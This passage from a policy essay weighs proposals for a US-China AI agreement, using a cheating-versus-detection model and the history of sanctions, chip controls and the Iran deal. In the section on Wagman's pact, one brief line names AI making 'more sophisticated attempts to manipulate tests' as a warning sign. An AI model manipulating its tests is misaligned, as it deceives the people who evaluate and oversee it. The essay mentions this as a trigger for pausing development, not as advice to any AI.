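L is the difference between how Washington would treat China if it complied and how it would treat China if it cheated. Suppose L is 20, with 6 for the benefits of the agreement, 6 for access to American chips and cloud services, and 8 for trade. If Washington has already cut off that access, L falls to 14. With G still at 10, Beijing would keep the agreement only if it believed the chance of detection was at least 71 percent, up from 50 percent.

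Washington could restore the threat by including relief from export controls in the deal and withdrawing that relief if China broke the agreement. McGuire rules this out, at least for the AI talks, because he wants export controls kept off the agenda. Relief would also bring back the problems of trading chips for safety commitments.

McGuire answers that American AI would replace the lost threat. If much better American models made Beijing fear both detection and reprisal, they would raise p and L. His policy could also lower G, though he does not discuss this, because a secret Chinese project with fewer chips would be smaller, slower and less likely to succeed.

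But China's fear of American AI could also raise G, because catching up in secret would remove a larger threat. The table shows how much the result depends on these effects. All its numbers are invented.

| Situation | G | L | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China still has American chips and cloud access to lose | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Washington has removed that access and offers no relief | 10 | 14 | 71% |
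| No access, and a shortage of chips makes cheating less useful | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| No access, but fear of reprisal adds 10 to L | 10 | 24 | 42% |
| The same fear, but it also makes catching up more valuable | 15 | 24 | 63% |

Some evidence suggests that Washington is already imposing restrictions it could have held back as a threat. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington did not publicly offer to lift the rule in return for a safety commitment from China.

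The threat to stop selling H200s may not deter China much either. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the chip while their country tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times. If he is right, they would lose little from cancelled sales. Washington has approved a large number of the chips for sale, which suggests stronger demand, but companies may not buy all of them. In the same interview, Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in making chips, which supports McGuire's case. A country that can't replace American chips would find it harder to run a large secret project without them.

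There is weaker evidence that fear of stronger American AI would make China comply. An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows that he worries about AI-assisted hacking, but not that this fear would make China keep an agreement.

McGuire does not say what form American retaliation would take. If it meant a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre, Beijing might doubt that Washington would risk war with a nuclear-armed country over a training run. The threat would also fail to deter cheating if Chinese leaders expected the United States to use its AI against them whatever they did, because complying would not make them safer. For McGuire's strategy to work, Beijing must therefore believe both that the United States would retaliate if China cheated and that it would hold back if China complied.

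China's past conduct suggests that threatening a penalty can work better than imposing one. The threat of sanctions helped produce the 2015 hacking agreement, while the sanctions Washington reimposed in 1993 led a Chinese diplomat to question China's missile promise. These cases do not prove that tighter chip controls would fail, because neither involved a large technological lead.

Maximum pressure could still help by limiting what China could build in secret. That is a better argument for it than the fear of reprisal, and it holds even if Beijing doesn't believe American threats. But if Washington also wants the controls to deter a breach, it needs to keep something in the agreement that China would not want to lose.

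### Alternatives to maximum pressure

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would avoid the enforcement problem by asking for much less. They want officials and technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and reliability failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. It would exclude export controls, China's open-source models and China's access to American models.

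The two sides would not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". G would be close to zero because neither side would have made a promise it wanted to break. The exchange could start quickly and would continue despite considerable distrust. It would also leave both governments free to build whatever they liked.

The United States might also gain intelligence from talks with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read her remarks might reasonably try to reveal less by sending less knowledgeable people to the next meeting.

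Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023, but in May 2026 he told The Wire China that they had left China only about six months behind. He would not give them up unilaterally but would consider loosening them in return for an agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading.

The US and Chinese governments would each review their companies' models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open versions of the most dangerous ones. Mallaby thinks other countries would have to follow because none of them has an AI industry independent of both the US and China.

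His optimism about China comes partly from an eight-day book tour, where people raised AI safety unprompted in about thirty conversations. He spoke mostly with researchers and technology companies interested in a book about AI. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. The trip is good evidence that some influential Chinese people care about safety, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

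The keeping condition is easier to meet for Mallaby's bargain than for a limit on development. Anyone can see when a company publishes an open model, so p would be close to 1, and L would need to be only slightly larger than G. Mallaby admits that G may not be zero. China could restrict a powerful hacking model at home and let an open version spread abroad, where it would mainly disrupt Western systems. The US government would notice immediately but could not recall the copies.

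Mallaby also reports two objections from friends. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thinks that unacceptable uses of AI are harder to define in a treaty than nuclear weapons. McGuire argues that chip shortages will hurt China more as models need more computing power. If McGuire is right, Washington could get more in return for relaxing the controls later, though waiting would give China longer to develop its own chips.

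Wagman proposes a pact in which the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up. If the signs appeared, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Her possible signs include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing power use.

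Pausing before a model becomes dangerous would make an agreement easier to enforce, because the other side would have more time to discover a breach while it could still be reversed. However, some of the signs that would trigger a pause would be hard to see from outside. Satellites may reveal a new data centre, but only the company knows how much of its research is done by AI. The leading country would also probably show these signs first, so the pact might begin by stopping American developers while Chinese ones caught up.

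Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly, that compliance becomes strategically rational". The two governments would not need to trust each other's intentions, but they would have to trust the measurements and believe that the penalties would be imposed.

Wagman (2026), who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, urged governments to draw on people who have turned shared risks into binding commitments between parties that distrust each other. The task force is an international body that sets rules against money laundering. Its members assess one another and publish lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with those countries. A similar list for AI could put real pressure on a small country, but it would probably put less on China or the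 United States, because few companies could afford to avoid either.

### Would Washington keep its side?

Beijing has to apply the same condition to the United States. It may have a better chance of noticing a breach by an American company, since journalists, employees and the companies themselves reveal a good deal. A secret military project would be much harder to find.

China would also need a way to penalize an American breach. It could resume its own restricted work, but the further behind it was, the less that would worry Washington. If the United States gained 10 by cheating and China could impose a loss of only 8, the United States would come out ahead even if China were certain to notice. Maximum pressure on China might therefore make its promise more reliable but the American promise less reliable.

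China does have ways to retaliate that don't depend on its AI. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and then suspended them under a trade truce. Restoring the controls would hurt the United States however large the gap in AI capability between the two countries. It might also start a wider trade war, so Beijing would probably threaten it only over a serious breach.

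Another difficulty is what Fearon calls a problem of credible commitment. Even if the United States kept every limit in an agreement that left it ahead, it could later use its stronger position to demand concessions from China. It cannot easily promise that a future president won't do this.

The best-known reason for doubt is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which China helped negotiate. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The United States later punished Chinese companies for buying Iranian oil.

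Trump's defenders could say that he had campaigned against the agreement, that the Senate had not approved it as a treaty, and that he left openly. These points offer Beijing only limited reassurance, because verification does not protect against a partner that announces its departure, and the United States has also left treaties that the Senate did approve, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

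American policy on chips has been even less predictable. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision in July and agreed in August to take a share of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the stronger H200. The restrictions of November 2026 followed. That same week, CNA reported, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

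None of these changes broke a safety agreement, and some favoured China. Washington has also surprised its own companies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the stronger Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

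This unpredictability makes it harder to deter Chinese cheating, because China has less to lose by cheating if Washington may cut off the benefits anyway. In the earlier example, L is 20, and 6 of that comes from access to chips and cloud services. If Beijing sees only an even chance of keeping that access when it complies, that part of L is worth 3. L then falls to 17, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50 to 59 percent.

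Trump's statements about AI add to the uncertainty. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. But at the Shenzhen summit he said that "we have to be careful", and on his return he promised "joint guardrails". Beijing could reasonably conclude that he might sign an agreement, but still not know how long he would stand by it.

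Trump may also be less able to keep his promises. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this had reduced his room to do so. The new majority won't necessarily oppose AI limits. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But Congress might support limits on American companies and still object to the chip sales Trump had offered China in return.

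Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, though they expected to meet for a fourth time in a year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Frequent meetings and short deadlines give each side regular chances to withhold something, but little reason to count on benefits several years away.

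Dividing a bargain into stages can help manage doubts on both sides. Suppose that each of five stages offers a gain of 2 from cheating and a benefit of 3 to each country if both comply. A government that cheated in the first stage would risk losing the four later stages, worth 12 in total, so a 17 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. In the fourth stage, only one later stage, worth 3, would remain, and the necessary chance would rise to 67 percent. In the last stage, a cheater would have nothing left to lose unless both countries expected another agreement to follow. Stages would work for exchanges of information, inspections or cloud access, which governments can increase gradually. They would give much less protection if a single secret breach could produce a lasting lead.
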